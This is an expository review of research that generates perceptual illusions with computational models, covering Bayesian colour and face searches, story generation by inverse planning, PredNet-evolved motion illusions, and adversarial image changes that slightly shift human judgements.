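The scenes for the colour search contain two kinds of wedge-shaped pencil eraser under a single light. Erasers are matte, so they have no shiny highlights that would reveal the lighting, and they come in so many colours that the model can reasonably treat all colours as equally likely. The prior for the light's colour temperature is centred on 6,500 kelvin, roughly daylight, with a standard deviation of 1,000 kelvin. The search adjusts the light and the erasers to maximize the difference between the inferred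 colours and the true ones. An extra term keeps the two erasers different, which makes the pictures more interesting.

Chandra and colleagues look for images that people see differently by searching for ones that a single model gets wrong. They reason that viewers differ in what they assume about lighting, which is also a leading explanation for The Dress. Viewers whose assumptions match the model's should make the same mistake, and the others should see the true colours.

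Sixty people took part online, during the day and with blue-light filters switched off. They saw the six hand-picked illusions in random order, with the low-scoring controls in between. Participants set the colour of each eraser with a colour picker while a second picture showed their choices under neutral light, and they rated their confidence. The team excluded the 25 people who failed attention checks. The remaining 35 reported similar hues for the controls, with slight variation in saturation, but widely varying hues for the illusions.

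The paper shows this result in plots of colour swatches and gives no statistic for the spread, but the difference in spread between the illusions and the controls is large. Variation between people's screens is unlikely to explain it, because each person saw the illusions and the controls on the same screen.

The illusions may also contain less information about colour, which would be a more serious problem. Under strongly coloured light, quite different erasers can produce nearly the same pixels, so people's answers may vary because they are guessing. The search doesn't exclude such images. Chandra and colleagues wanted images that made the model confidently wrong, but their published score uses only the average of the sampled colours. If half the samples are red and half are green, the average is a muddy yellow, which can be far from the true colour even though the model isn't confident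 in any colour.

The confidence ratings help with this problem. The published examples include viewers who gave very different colours for the same image and rated their confidence at 7 out of 10 or more for both erasers. The team picked these examples by hand, so the examples show that such viewers exist but not how common they are. Showing each person the same image twice would be a good further test, since someone who is guessing should give different answers and someone who really sees pink should not.

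Earlier attempts to imitate The Dress took more manual work. Chandra and colleagues describe one from 2020, in which Christoph Witzel and Matteo Toscani transferred the original colours to new objects. This kept the effect but couldn't produce new colour schemes. In 2019 Pascal Wallisch and Michael Karlovich photographed coloured slippers with white socks under light that made the slippers look grey. Most viewers still saw coloured slippers, but some saw grey slippers with coloured socks. This illusion depends on the specific expectation that socks are usually white, and it needed careful tuning. The eraser search relies only on general assumptions about light and takes minutes on one graphics card.

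### Tables at a false distance

A table twice as large and twice as far away takes up the same part of a picture. People resolve this ambiguity by assuming that tables have ordinary sizes. The second surrogate builds in this assumption by limiting every dimension of a table to between 0.5 and 4 units. Its input is the positions of the tables' corners in the flat image, not pixels. The search varies the tables and the camera so that one table seems closer to the centre of the scene than it is. In one result, two tables appear to be stacked until the camera moves and reveals that they stand far apart.

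There is little evidence of how people see these images. Chandra and colleagues write that human intuitions are "fooled" along with the model, and readers can check this on the printed figures, but the paper reports no experiment with human participants. The effect is hardly in doubt, since it is forced perspective, which also makes a tourist seem to hold a monument in one hand.

The tourist's monument has a real size, but these tables exist only in a computer, so it is less obvious what a viewer gets wrong about them. If the program had rendered two stacked tables instead, the picture would have been practically the same and the viewer would have been right. But with the grey squares, anyone can expose the mistake by measuring the image.

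### Faces that change expression with the light

For the third application, Chandra and colleagues searched for a face that seems to change expression when the light moves to the opposite side. They used the Basel Face Model, which generates a three-dimensional head from two lists of numbers, one for identity and one for expression. The surrogate infers the expression from a rendered image, and the search maximizes the difference between the expressions inferred for the two light positions.

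The researchers 3D-printed their three favourite results and reproduced the effect by shining a flashlight on them. A printed face's expression doesn't change, so anyone who sees it change is mistaken about a real object. This is better evidence than a rendered table. But it is based on the researchers' own impressions of faces they had hoped would work, and they didn't test outside viewers.

Nine out of ten runs produced nothing convincing, most often because the model's inferences differed from people's. In unusual lighting, the model often inferred the right expression where people would not. If people misread the expression on a face lit from below but the model infers it correctly, the image gets a low score, and the search moves away from an illusion that would have worked on people.

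The model has an unfair advantage because it infers the face with the same head model and renderer that produced the image. Its prior also makes every lighting direction equally likely, whereas people tend to assume that light comes from above. Giving the model this bias might make its errors more like people's. Chandra and colleagues expect that tuning the model to people would raise the yield of illusions, but they didn't try it.

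Their explanation accounts better for the illusions that the search missed than for the unconvincing faces it returned. In those faces, the model presumably inferred two different expressions and people didn't, which is the opposite mismatch. The two problems could be connected, since a search that finds few human errors in its surrogate will return whatever other errors the surrogate makes. The head model also came mostly from European faces, and the renderer left out the shadows that one part of a face casts on another, so some illusions failed in print.

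### Do small models transfer better than neural networks?

Chandra and colleagues chose Bayesian models because they believed that ordinary image classifiers don't make the same mistakes as people. Images made for classifiers were known to affect people only when viewing was very brief or the choice of answers was restricted, whereas The Dress works under natural conditions. In his MIT master's thesis, *Inverse Inverse Graphics* (2023), Chandra claims more generally that the optimized images transfer because Bayesian models capture human intuitions better than typical neural networks do.

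This was a fair reading of the evidence on classifiers in 2022. The next year, *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023) reported that small image changes found using adversarially trained networks strongly altered which category people chose. An earlier counterexample outside classification was RestoreNet, the small restoration network of Gomez-Villa and colleagues, which predicted people's brightness judgements under unlimited viewing almost as well as ODOG. The problem seems to lie with networks trained in the ordinary way to name objects, not with neural networks in general.

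The comparison also confounds the choice of surrogate with the choice of search space. An attack on a classifier can usually change every pixel, so it can find patterns that affect only the network. The eraser search adjusts about eight numbers, three for each eraser's colour and a couple for the light. Every image it can produce shows erasers under a lamp, so it has little chance to exploit a quirk of the model that people don't share. Illusions found using a neural network trained to estimate surface colours might transfer to people just as well if the search were restricted to the same scenes, but none of the studies tested this.

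A small Bayesian model has explicit assumptions, which is an advantage whatever the transfer rate. When an illusion fails, a researcher can look for the wrong assumption and change it, as with the lighting direction for faces. But someone has to write a new model for every effect, and must already suspect what viewers assume.

### Acting for a Bayesian audience

The 2022 paper ended by suggesting that the same reversal could apply to stories. Chandra, Li and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*. They started from an established model in which people work out what someone wants by asking which goal would make that person's actions sensible. Planning leads from a goal to actions, and the observer reverses it. An actor reverses it again by choosing actions that will make an audience infer a particular goal.

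Their example is a baby who could crawl towards candy or a cupcake. The best route to the cupcake might also suit a baby who wanted the candy, so an actor playing a baby who wants the cupcake should take a less efficient route that makes sense only for the cupcake.

Most of their animations take place in a kitchen, where a strong robot can push a weak cube of cheese around a grid. The cheese wants to reach a pink or a green tile, and the robot may want to help, hinder or ignore it. The simulated viewer starts with no opinion and updates the probability of each combination of goals after every move. For a hypothesis $H$ about the goals, the viewer takes the probability of action $a$ in situation $s$ to be

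$$P(a \mid s, H) \propto e^{\beta Q_H(s,a)}$$

where $Q_H$ measures how much the action serves those goals and $\beta = 2$ determines how reliably characters choose the best one. To make the robot look helpful, the search maximizes the sum, over all moments of the animation, of the probability that the robot is helping. The moves are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. The program instead tries 500 random starting positions and builds each story by adding the best-scoring move at every step.

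Changing only the score produces other stories. For a plot twist, the program rewards a high probability of helping in the first half and of hindering in the second. In the resulting story, the robot pushes the cheese to the pink tile, then keeps pushing and traps it against the wall.

The viewer model needed changes before the search. Earlier researchers had tested it only on stories they had designed themselves, in which every character behaved sensibly. A search can also produce stories in which characters behave senselessly, so Chandra and colleagues added the hypothesis that a character is acting at random and rewarded stories in which this seemed unlikely. They also penalized stories with an implausible amount of luck. For example, the cheese succeeds in 60% of its attempts to move, so real viewers would find ten failures in a row contrived. A model can fit people well on ordinary material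 and still need such safeguards before anyone optimizes against it.

In the main experiment, 98 people watched animations and said whether the robot was helping, hindering or indifferent, or whether this was unclear. The comparison animations came from "naive" planning, in which the robot pursues its goal as efficiently as it can.

| Intended relationship | Optimized for viewers | Naive planning |
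|---|---|---|
| Helping | 73% | 6% |
| Hindering | 62% | 29% |
| Indifferent | 73% | 75% |

The percentages are the shares of viewers who reported the intended relationship. The team used 20 animations of each kind from consecutive random seeds, so these results don't depend on hand-picking, unlike the colour and face results. The 6% is a weak baseline because naive planning started from random situations, and in many of them the cheese needed no help and the two characters never interacted. The optimizer could choose its starting situation, which may account for much of the gap.

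A second experiment is closer to an illusion. In a physics simulation, a hopping figure modelled on a desk lamp drags a box up a hill. Gradient descent altered the figure's movements to maximize the simulated viewer's confidence that a light box was heavy. Thirty-five people then saw pairs of animations and chose the heavier box. When the movements were unaltered, they picked the heavy box over the light one 97% of the time. When the movements were altered to make a light box look heavy, they judged it heavier than an equally light box 95.7% of the time, and 68.6% judged it heavier than a box that weighed five times as much.

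These viewers misjudged a quantity that has a definite value, at least within the simulation, and every number in the comparison comes from people outside the project. However, there was no control that made random changes of the same size to the hopper's motion. Any clumsy movement might make a box look heavy, so this control would have shown how much the search contributed.

The method is limited to small worlds because its exact calculations require more computation as the number of places, characters, possible goals and moves grows. Chandra and colleagues cite work showing that a neural network can do this kind of goal inference about 10,000 times faster, but with roughly 10% lower accuracy. They worry that a network would be least reliable on surprising stories, which are the ones they want to make.

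### Emotions and other models of the mind

*Storytelling as Inverse Inverse Planning* (Chandra, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented the work to cognitive scientists as a theory of what storytellers do. *Intervening on Emotions by Planning Over a Theory of Mind* (Chen, Houlihan and colleagues, 2024) then extended it to emotions, using a television game in which two players secretly choose to split or steal a jackpot. Participants saw the outcome of a round and could change one player's choice, or leave both unchanged, to make a particular player feel more of an emotion such as guilt or relief.

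Chen and colleagues recruited 300 people and dropped the fastest 10%. The probabilities their model assigned to each change correlated with people's choices at 0.86, compared with 0.46 for a version that considered only money. In a second experiment, people also set the size of the jackpot. For some emotions, they almost unanimously made it large, while the model had little preference. Both experiments measured whether people plan as the model does, not whether a player in the chosen situation would actually feel guilty or relieved, which is the question that corresponds to transfer.

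Chandra still lists how artists, teachers and leaders influence people's thoughts and feelings among the questions behind his research, but his recent work concentrates on modeling the audience. In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) describe memo, a programming language for such models with built-in words like "knows", "wants" and "thinks". They propose that removing "thinks" gives a model of a three-year-old who can't yet understand that someone else holds a false belief. Researchers could use variants like this to search for a story that misleads one kind of viewer and not another, much as people saw the erasers differently depending on their assumptions about the light.

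## Motion illusions evolved against a video-prediction network

Illusory motion is a misjudgement illusion in which a still picture appears to drift or rotate. The best-known example is Rotating Snakes, which the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka published in 2003. Its rings repeat a sequence of black, blue, white and yellow elements, and most people see them turn in the direction of that sequence. The illusion also works with dark grey in place of blue and light grey in place of yellow.

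The illusory motion comes in short episodes, which start when the pattern appears or when the viewer blinks or moves their eyes. Episodes lasted one to seven seconds in the experiments in *Pupil dilation underlies the peripheral drift illusion* (Mather and Cavanagh, 2025). In *A Motion Illusion Reveals Mechanisms of Perceptual Stabilization*, Beer, Heckel and Greenlee (2008) found the effect only in peripheral vision. Vision scientists still disagree about the cause, so designers usually arrive at such patterns by trial and error.

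### A network that predicts the next frame

Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) tested an explanation of motion illusions based on predictive coding in *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*. According to this theory, the brain constantly predicts the next signals from the eyes and uses its errors to improve the predictions. These signals take time to process, so predicting helps people act on where a moving object is now. If people perceive the prediction rather than the raw signal, a still picture that resembles a moment of real movement might appear to move.

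The team used PredNet, a video-prediction network that other researchers had built along these lines. Each of its four layers predicts its own next input and passes the error to the layer above. It was trained on about 530,000 frames from cameras on the caps of visitors to Disney World, and nobody had chosen the frames with illusions in mind. After training, it could predict which way a propeller was turning in a new film.

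To test an illusion, the team fed PredNet 20 copies of the same picture. The correct 21st frame is another copy, but PredNet predicted a slightly different one, which the team fed back in to get a 22nd. Rotating Snakes turned from one predicted frame to the next in the direction that people report. In a picture with four rings, the average shift was 0.081 pixels, compared with 0.013 in a control whose rearranged elements don't appear to move.

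These shifts are tiny, but a search can maximize them. They reproduce the human experience only roughly. For example, all four rings turned at once in the predictions, whereas people don't see rotation in a ring they are attending to. The team's note on its shared files, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*, reports that the training video wrongly repeated frames. That mistake doesn't account for the result, because a network the team later shared, trained on corrected data, still predicted the rotation when Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) tested it for *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*.

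### How the generator scores a pattern

In *Evolutionary Generation of Visual Motion Illusions*, Sinapayen and Watanabe (2021) used PredNet as the surrogate in a system called EIGen (Evolutionary Illusion Generator). A revised version of the paper adds a test on people.

EIGen encodes each image as a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its brightness or colour. Neighbouring positions usually give similar outputs, so CPPNs readily draw smooth gradients. EIGen repeats the pattern around concentric bands and inverts it from one band to the next, a layout similar to many versions of Rotating Snakes. Sinapayen and Watanabe note that this layout isn't enough to create illusory motion; random colours arranged this way, for example, don't appear to move.

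PredNet then receives 20 copies of the image, and the program measures the motion in its predictions with a standard technique, the Lucas–Kanade method. This assumes that everything in a small window has moved by the same amount, $u$ pixels across and $v$ pixels down, and finds the values that minimize

$$\sum_{\text{window}} \left(I_x u + I_y v + I_t\right)^2$$

Here $I_x$ and $I_y$ are the slopes of brightness across and down the image, and $I_t$ is the change in brightness at the same point from one frame to the next. Suppose brightness rises by 0.1 per pixel from left to right, and every point is 0.01 darker in the second frame. The method estimates a shift of 0.1 pixels to the right, because moving the image that far would darken every point by 0.01. It would give the same estimate if the picture had dimmed by 0.01 without moving.

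The score is higher when there are many motion vectors and when they are large but not huge, since huge ones usually come from instabilities in the measurement. It is also higher when vectors agree in direction with some of their neighbours and point the opposite way to others.

Sinapayen and Watanabe chose these conditions after seeing other scores fail. When they evolved images with scores that didn't meet all four, PredNet predicted motion, but neither they nor the people they asked informally saw any. They can't explain why people need opposing motion nearby when the network doesn't. The score and the ring layout therefore give EIGen information about human vision beyond what the surrogate supplies, and the search might have done much worse without them.

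### Selection and mutation

The search uses NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm from 2002 that evolves the structure of a network along with its connection strengths. The population has five species of ten CPPNs each. After scoring each generation, the program mutates the best CPPNs to make the next one. A mutation can change a connection's strength or add a connection or unit, so the patterns can grow more complex. Because CPPNs compete mainly within their own species, an unusual pattern has time to improve before it must beat the established ones. Sinapayen and Watanabe usually stop the search when the best image no longer changes or the score looks high.

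The paper gives no reason for choosing evolution over gradient search, which Gomez-Villa and colleagues used with image generators, except that evolution suits CPPNs. But there are good reasons for the choice. A CPPN either has an extra unit or doesn't, so the score has no gradient for adding one. The Lucas–Kanade program also starts by picking out distinctive points in the image, and a small change can create or remove such a point, which can make the number of vectors jump. PredNet itself is differentiable, so gradient search would be possible with a fixed CPPN and a smoother measure of motion. Evolution works without those changes, but it needs about 50 runs of PredNet per generation.

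### From informal viewing to 293 participants

The 2021 version of the paper contained no formal human data. Sinapayen and Watanabe relied on their own viewing and informal polls, and they described a proper test as "the most crucial step" still missing. Poll respondents who saw motion reported the predicted kind, such as rotation, but apparently in the opposite direction to the prediction. Sinapayen and Watanabe had several hypotheses about this reversal but no firm explanation.

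On 28 March 2025, 293 participants rated ten images online from 0 (no illusion) to 5 (a strong illusion). Two were known illusions: Rotating Snakes and a version of the Fraser–Wilcox illusion, a 1979 design based on brightness gradients. EIGen had generated the other eight: four greyscale gradient patterns, two colour patterns, a pattern in pure black and white, and a control. The analysis divided each person's ratings by that person's highest rating, so a score of 1 indicates a top-rated image for that person, not necessarily a vivid illusion.

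Rotating Snakes had a median score of 1, far above the rest. Fraser–Wilcox had a median of 0.25, and the greyscale patterns with predicted rotation scored slightly higher, followed by those with predicted expansion or contraction. The colour patterns, the black-and-white pattern and the control all had medians of 0. The error bars for the generated images overlapped, so their exact order is not reliable.

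Most participants saw some motion in the greyscale rotating patterns, and about a third did in the colour ones. These shares may be too low, because the analysis sorted the scores into three bins of equal width and labelled the lowest "no motion". That bin would include anyone who rated an image at less than a third of their own maximum. Every answer for the control fell in the lowest bin, so participants weren't just reporting motion everywhere.

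PredNet was less successful at predicting the kind of motion. Participants mainly reported rotation, even for most of the images where it had predicted expansion or contraction. Only one image led a majority to report expansion or contraction as predicted. The answer categories didn't separate clockwise from anticlockwise, so the test can't show whether the direction was reversed, as it was in the earlier polls. EIGen's scores also differed from the human ratings, and Sinapayen and Watanabe concede that they can't tell whether a weak illusion is due to the network or their scoring rule.

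The test shows that EIGen can make greyscale images that seem to move for many people. It doesn't show how often the search succeeds, or how many ring patterns with similar gradients would work without evolution. Estimating the latter would require testing a set of such patterns with low scores, rather than just one control.

### Familiar gradients

Some of the evolved patterns are close copies of existing ones. When Sinapayen and Watanabe allowed only pure black and pure white, the search always produced a circular version of Kitaoka's "medaka school" design. PredNet predicted very little motion for it, and one of the two authors sees no motion in either version. Another frequent result resembles Kitaoka's 2011 variation on the Fraser–Wilcox illusion.

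The greyscale patterns that worked best also belong to this family. They repeat an uneven brightness gradient around a ring, and the direction of motion depends on the direction of the gradient. In *Artificial Perception Meets Psychophysics, Revealing a Fundamental Law of Illusory Motion* (2021), Kobayashi and Watanabe trace both Fraser–Wilcox and Rotating Snakes to such gradients, though the two illusions arrange them differently. EIGen's images are new, but none is clearly a new kind of illusion. The colour patterns are harder to match with earlier designs, but they barely worked.

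### Strips from a photograph and a painting

Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022), in *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, used PredNet to look for illusions in existing pictures. They ran it on 300 motion illusions and on 1,200 ordinary photographs and paintings, divided into four groups. The average predicted motion, in arbitrary units, was 0.71 for the illusions and between 0.035 and 0.052 for the other groups. This separates the illusions well, but Kitaoka had designed all but one of them, so they may share a style.

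A few ordinary pictures contained patches where the network predicted unusually large motion. The team cut one narrow strip from a building in a photograph and another from columns in a painting, then repeated each strip 20 times around a ring. Five people, two of them authors, viewed the rings in peripheral vision for half a second at a time. The team rotated the rings at 15 different speeds and found, for each viewer, the speed at which the real rotation cancelled the illusory one, making "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" equally likely answers.

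This measure is more exact than a rating. All five viewers saw the photograph's ring turn anticlockwise, at 0.18 to 0.48 degrees per second, and the painting's ring turn clockwise, at 0.29 to 0.96 degrees per second. PredNet's predictions for the original strips implied anticlockwise motion for both. When the team gave it the finished rings, it predicted no consistent rotation for the photograph's ring and hardly any motion for the painting's.

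The team used PredNet to find two patterns that work on people, but PredNet predicted the direction of motion correctly for only one. The study also included no rings made from strips for which PredNet predicted no motion. These illusions usually consist of an uneven gradient repeated around a ring, so many of those strips might have worked too.

### Does the network err for the same reason as people?

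Sinapayen and Watanabe present their results as support for predictive coding. A network trained on ordinary video made errors on new images, and people then made similar errors. This suggests to them that the network resembles human vision more than superficially.

Kirubeswaran and Storrs found that the original result depends heavily on chance. They trained ten more PredNets on the same footage, starting from different random weights. For Rotating Snakes, four predicted rotation in the direction people see, one predicted the opposite direction, and five predicted only weak motion or no rotation. Neither these networks nor ten others trained on greyscale film predicted rotation for the greyscale version, though people see it rotate. The networks that predicted video better also tended slightly to predict less illusory motion, whereas the opposite would be more likely if the illusion were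 a by-product of good prediction.

They also found differences in how the errors arise. Earlier researchers had recorded neurons in macaques that respond to some elements of the pattern sooner than to others, which could produce a false motion signal. PredNet's units did not show this simple delay. For bars filled with a colour gradient, the shared network predicted motion towards the end that contrasted more with the background, whereas the direction of the motion people see depends on brightness.

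Several rival explanations do not involve prediction. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, reproduce the illusion with standard motion detectors whose output levels off for strong signals. Their model also accounts for the weak motion in the opposite direction that people see with certain combinations of grey.

Mather and Cavanagh propose that changes in pupil size cause the illusion. The pupil shrinks after a blink, an eye movement or the appearance of a pattern, then slowly widens. In their four participants, the widening let in about 15% more light on average, and the illusion tended to last longer when the widening did. The sample was small and included both authors, but a demonstration also supports the idea. Brightening a still pattern on a screen makes it seem to move, and darkening it reverses the motion.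 If this account is right, PredNet's errors must have a different cause, because it has no pupils and receives 20 identical frames.

The two kinds of error might still have something in common. If PredNet's predictions gradually fade, the Lucas–Kanade method will report motion wherever there is a gradient, as in the example above. The eye's motion detectors could make a similar mistake when a widening pupil brightens the image. The search would then favour patterns that people also see moving, although the brightness changes for different reasons in the two cases. A prediction that darkens where the eye's image brightens would also produce the reversed direction that Sinapayen and Watanabe noticed. This is speculation, and it doesn't explain why PredNet fails on the greyscale Snakes. One test would be to replace PredNet with a program that only fades the picture and see whether evolution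 still finds working illusions.

The revised EIGen paper doesn't cite Kirubeswaran and Storrs, but it does say that other training videos would work as well, provided the resulting network responds to well-known motion illusions. Keeping a network that passes this check and discarding the rest is reasonable for making pictures, but it gives much weaker evidence for predictive coding, because the discarded networks also use predictive coding.

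More recent studies tested models that estimate motion rather than predict video, and did not include PredNet. In *Rotating Snakes Illusion Reveals Limitations of Visual-Motion Models in Explaining Human Vision*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that none of the models they tested reproduced the continuous rotation people see. The follow-up, *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, tested ten models with still frames, sudden onsets and simulated eye movements. Most detected little coherent motion in still frames and only tracked the displacement when the image shifted.

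The partial exception was Dual, a model with one channel for moving patterns of brightness and another for more complex features. With small simulated eye movements, it gave some rotation in the direction people see for the greyscale and blue-yellow versions, but often the opposite direction for red-green. In the 2025 test, the blue-yellow direction had been reversed. Because Dual responds to the greyscale Snakes and to eye movements, it is an interesting candidate for the surrogate model in a future search, which would have to simulate an eye movement for every image it scored.

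## Faint image changes that shift people's answers

People who see a brightness or motion illusion misjudge one property of what they are looking at but still recognize it. An image classifier, a network trained to name the object in a photograph, can get the object itself wrong, answering "truck" instead of "bear" after a change that most people would dismiss as noise. Until 2018 researchers generally assumed that such changes didn't affect people, but nobody had tested this thoroughly. Two overlapping teams, based mostly at Google, then tested it, and both found that the changes did affect people, though far less than they affected networks.

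### Ten networks and an imitation eye

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) could not calculate gradients through a human brain, so they relied on transfer, the tendency of images that fool some networks to fool others too. Earlier work had found that an image optimized to fool five networks at once is more likely to fool a sixth. Elsayed and colleagues optimized images against ten networks, hoping that the features that fooled all ten would be ones people also use.

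They chose three pairs of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, broccoli and cabbage. Starting from a photograph $X$ of a cat, say, the search repeats the step

$$X_{i+1} = \text{clip}_{X,\epsilon}\Big(X_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_X \log P(y \mid X_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the ten networks jointly assign to the target class $y$, here "dog". Each colour value of each pixel moves up or down by a small amount $\alpha$, whichever makes "dog" more probable. The clipping keeps every value within $\epsilon$ of the original, which is the perturbation budget. Elsayed and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 32 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, so a value of 128 could end up anywhere between 96 and 160. People could see the change on the screen, but anyone with time to look would still call the picture a cat.

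The team also put a layer in front of each network to imitate the eye, which sees sharply only near the centre of gaze. The layer blurs the picture more towards the edges, by an amount based on measurements of macaque vision and the participant's distance from the screen. The search for image changes therefore gains nothing from fine detail near the edges, which a participant staring at the middle could not see.

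Thirty-eight people took part. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns of 20 milliseconds each. Participants then pressed a button for one of the two classes. With longer exposures, people would have made too few mistakes for a small change in accuracy to show up. A short exposure also leaves the brain less time for feedback from later to earlier stages of vision. The ten networks lack this feedback.

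### What people reported after a glimpse

As a control, the team used photographs with the same pattern flipped upside down. The flipped patterns changed the answers of two networks outside the ensemble on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the original patterns fooled those networks between 57% and 89% of the time.

In another control, neither of the available answers was correct. In a session on cats and dogs, for example, participants might see an aeroplane with a pattern that pushed the networks towards "dog". If the patterns only made the picture harder to recognise, people would choose the targeted answer half the time. They chose it more than half the time for all three pairs, and most often for spiders and snakes. This is the study's best evidence because it shows that the patterns push people towards a particular answer, although the budget here was slightly larger, at 40.

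When the right answer was available, people made more mistakes with the adversarial pattern than with the flipped one. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran and colleagues, 2023) reanalyses these data and puts the increase in error rate at 4 to 9 percentage points. Most participants took part in sessions on more than one pair of classes, giving 91 comparisons in all, and accuracy was lower with the adversarial pattern in 61 of them.

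The paper's most striking example is a spider that people often took for a snake. According to slides from a talk that year by Elsayed and colleagues, four of six viewers called it a snake after a brief look, but none of 13 did when they could look longer. With only six viewers, though, random guessing would produce at least four "snake" answers about a third of the time, and the team picked this image out of many.

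According to the slides, the effect "mostly vanishes" with long viewing, but Veerabadran and colleagues later found that a difference still appeared when about 50 people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. The error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial pattern and 8.9% with the flipped one, a gap about as large as the lower end of the range for brief glimpses. They took this as a sign that the patterns may work partly by covering informative parts of the animal. The flipped control can't rule this out, because the flipped pattern falls on different parts.

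### Two copies of one photograph

In their main experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The pictures stayed on screen until the participant answered. Recognizing the object doesn't help, because both copies show the same object and differ only in their faint patterns.

The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16. With a budget of 2, a pixel value of 128 stays between 126 and 130. The search used six networks. It also rotated, shifted and resized the picture at random at every step, because participants would view it on their own screens from various distances. This favoured patterns that still worked after such changes.

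Each of the three experiments had almost 400 participants. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50%, averaged over the four budgets.

| The two copies | Question (example) | Predicted choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to look more or less like a cat to the networks | Which is more cat-like? | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object, altered towards "cat", or with the same pattern mirrored | Which is more cat-like? | 5 to 7 points |
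| An omelette, altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | Which is more cat-like? (or truck-like) | 5 to 7 points |

A possible flaw in the cat photographs is that the search might make a cat more cat-like to a network just by sharpening the picture, and less cat-like by blurring it. Mirroring the pattern can also make it less visible against the photograph. In a follow-up, people found the adversarial copies more distorted than the mirrored ones, but this didn't explain their choices.

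The omelettes are the most convincing case. Participants answered differently about the same two copies depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks, so they can't simply have preferred the clearer or stranger copy. But it's hard to know how people interpret the question when neither omelette looks anything like a cat.

### Two answers in a hundred

With the smallest budget, participants in the omelette experiment made the predicted choice 52% of the time. A network not used in the search made that choice 85.3% of the time.

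If 100 people guessed the answer to one of these questions, about 50 would choose the predicted copy. With the real pictures, 52 do, so the pattern changes two answers in 100. The total would be the same if four people always followed the pattern and the other 96 guessed, since half of the 96 would choose the predicted copy by chance. For the network, the pattern changes 35 answers in 100.

A bias of this size is too small to detect in one person. Each participant gave 96 answers, not counting attention checks. If the four budgets came up equally often, 24 of those answers were for the smallest one, and a rate of 52% would add about half an answer to the 12 expected from guessing. But 389 people together gave about 9,300 such answers. With that many, guessing would give a result within one percentage point of 50% about 19 times out of 20, so 52% is unlikely to be luck.

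A textbook model of such comparisons shows why the bias needn't involve seeing a cat. Suppose each copy gives the viewer a vague impression of how cat-like it is, and this impression varies randomly from one look to the next with standard deviation $\sigma$. The viewer picks whichever copy makes the stronger impression. If the pattern raises the average impression by $\delta$, the probability of the predicted choice is

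$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A $p$ of 0.52 requires a $\delta$ of only about 0.07 standard deviations. Both copies can therefore be hopelessly unlike a cat, and the tiny difference between them will still tip a few choices when someone insists on an answer.

Consistent with this, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Participants in the 2023 study made relatively few errors when naming the object in a single altered picture, even with a budget of 16. *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* likewise reports that people's categories are highly stable under small changes made with ordinary networks, but not under those made with adversarially trained ones.

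The 2018 experiment measured a small shift in the categories people chose. The paired pictures show a weaker effect, in which people can use some information from a pattern too faint to change what they see. Neither is an illusion in the sense that the two grey squares are.

Both teams worried that someone might alter a politician's photograph to make the face seem more or less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues add that an effect too weak to matter for one person could still be reliable across a population. But neither study tested judgements of trust, and the paired design removes the influence of the picture's main content, which dominates ordinary viewing. Someone who comes across a single photograph judges the whole face and has no second copy to compare it with.

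### What the patterns contain

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that both the imitation eye and the large number of networks helped, because a few sample images looked less like the target without them. In later experiments, the imitation eye produced no reliably large gain. The type of network seems to matter more. Convolutional networks build up their answer from small neighbourhoods of pixels, while self-attention networks can directly relate distant parts of a picture. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people adversarial images made with each type side by side, people clearly tended to choose the self-attention image as more like the target, such as a cat or a bird.

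The self-attention patterns contained more edges, often along the contours of the photographed object, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges. Across the three main experiments, how strongly a pair of pictures swayed people also correlated only weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with how strongly it swayed a separate network. A network could predict the average direction of people's answers but was poor at predicting which pictures would affect them.

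Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle regularities in natural images that involve many pixels at once. Their main evidence is that patterns from two very different kinds of network shifted people's answers, so the details of either design are unlikely to explain the effect. The inference is reasonable, but no experiment isolated those regularities and tested them.

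### Can people guess the machine's answer?

A similar dispute concerns images that look much stranger. In 2015 Nguyen and colleagues published patterns that the network AlexNet confidently named as everyday objects, and described some of them as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone doubted this. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), they took images from five published sets, told people that a machine had named them, and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

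People did better than chance in all eight experiments. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of participants who beat chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović and colleagues used the same data to calculate how often the average participant agreed with the machine.

| Task | Agreement expected by chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
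|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
| Machine's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Match a label to one of 8 images resembling television static | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 options | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 50% | 73% | 87% |
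| Rendered objects with altered textures | 50% | 60% | 83% |

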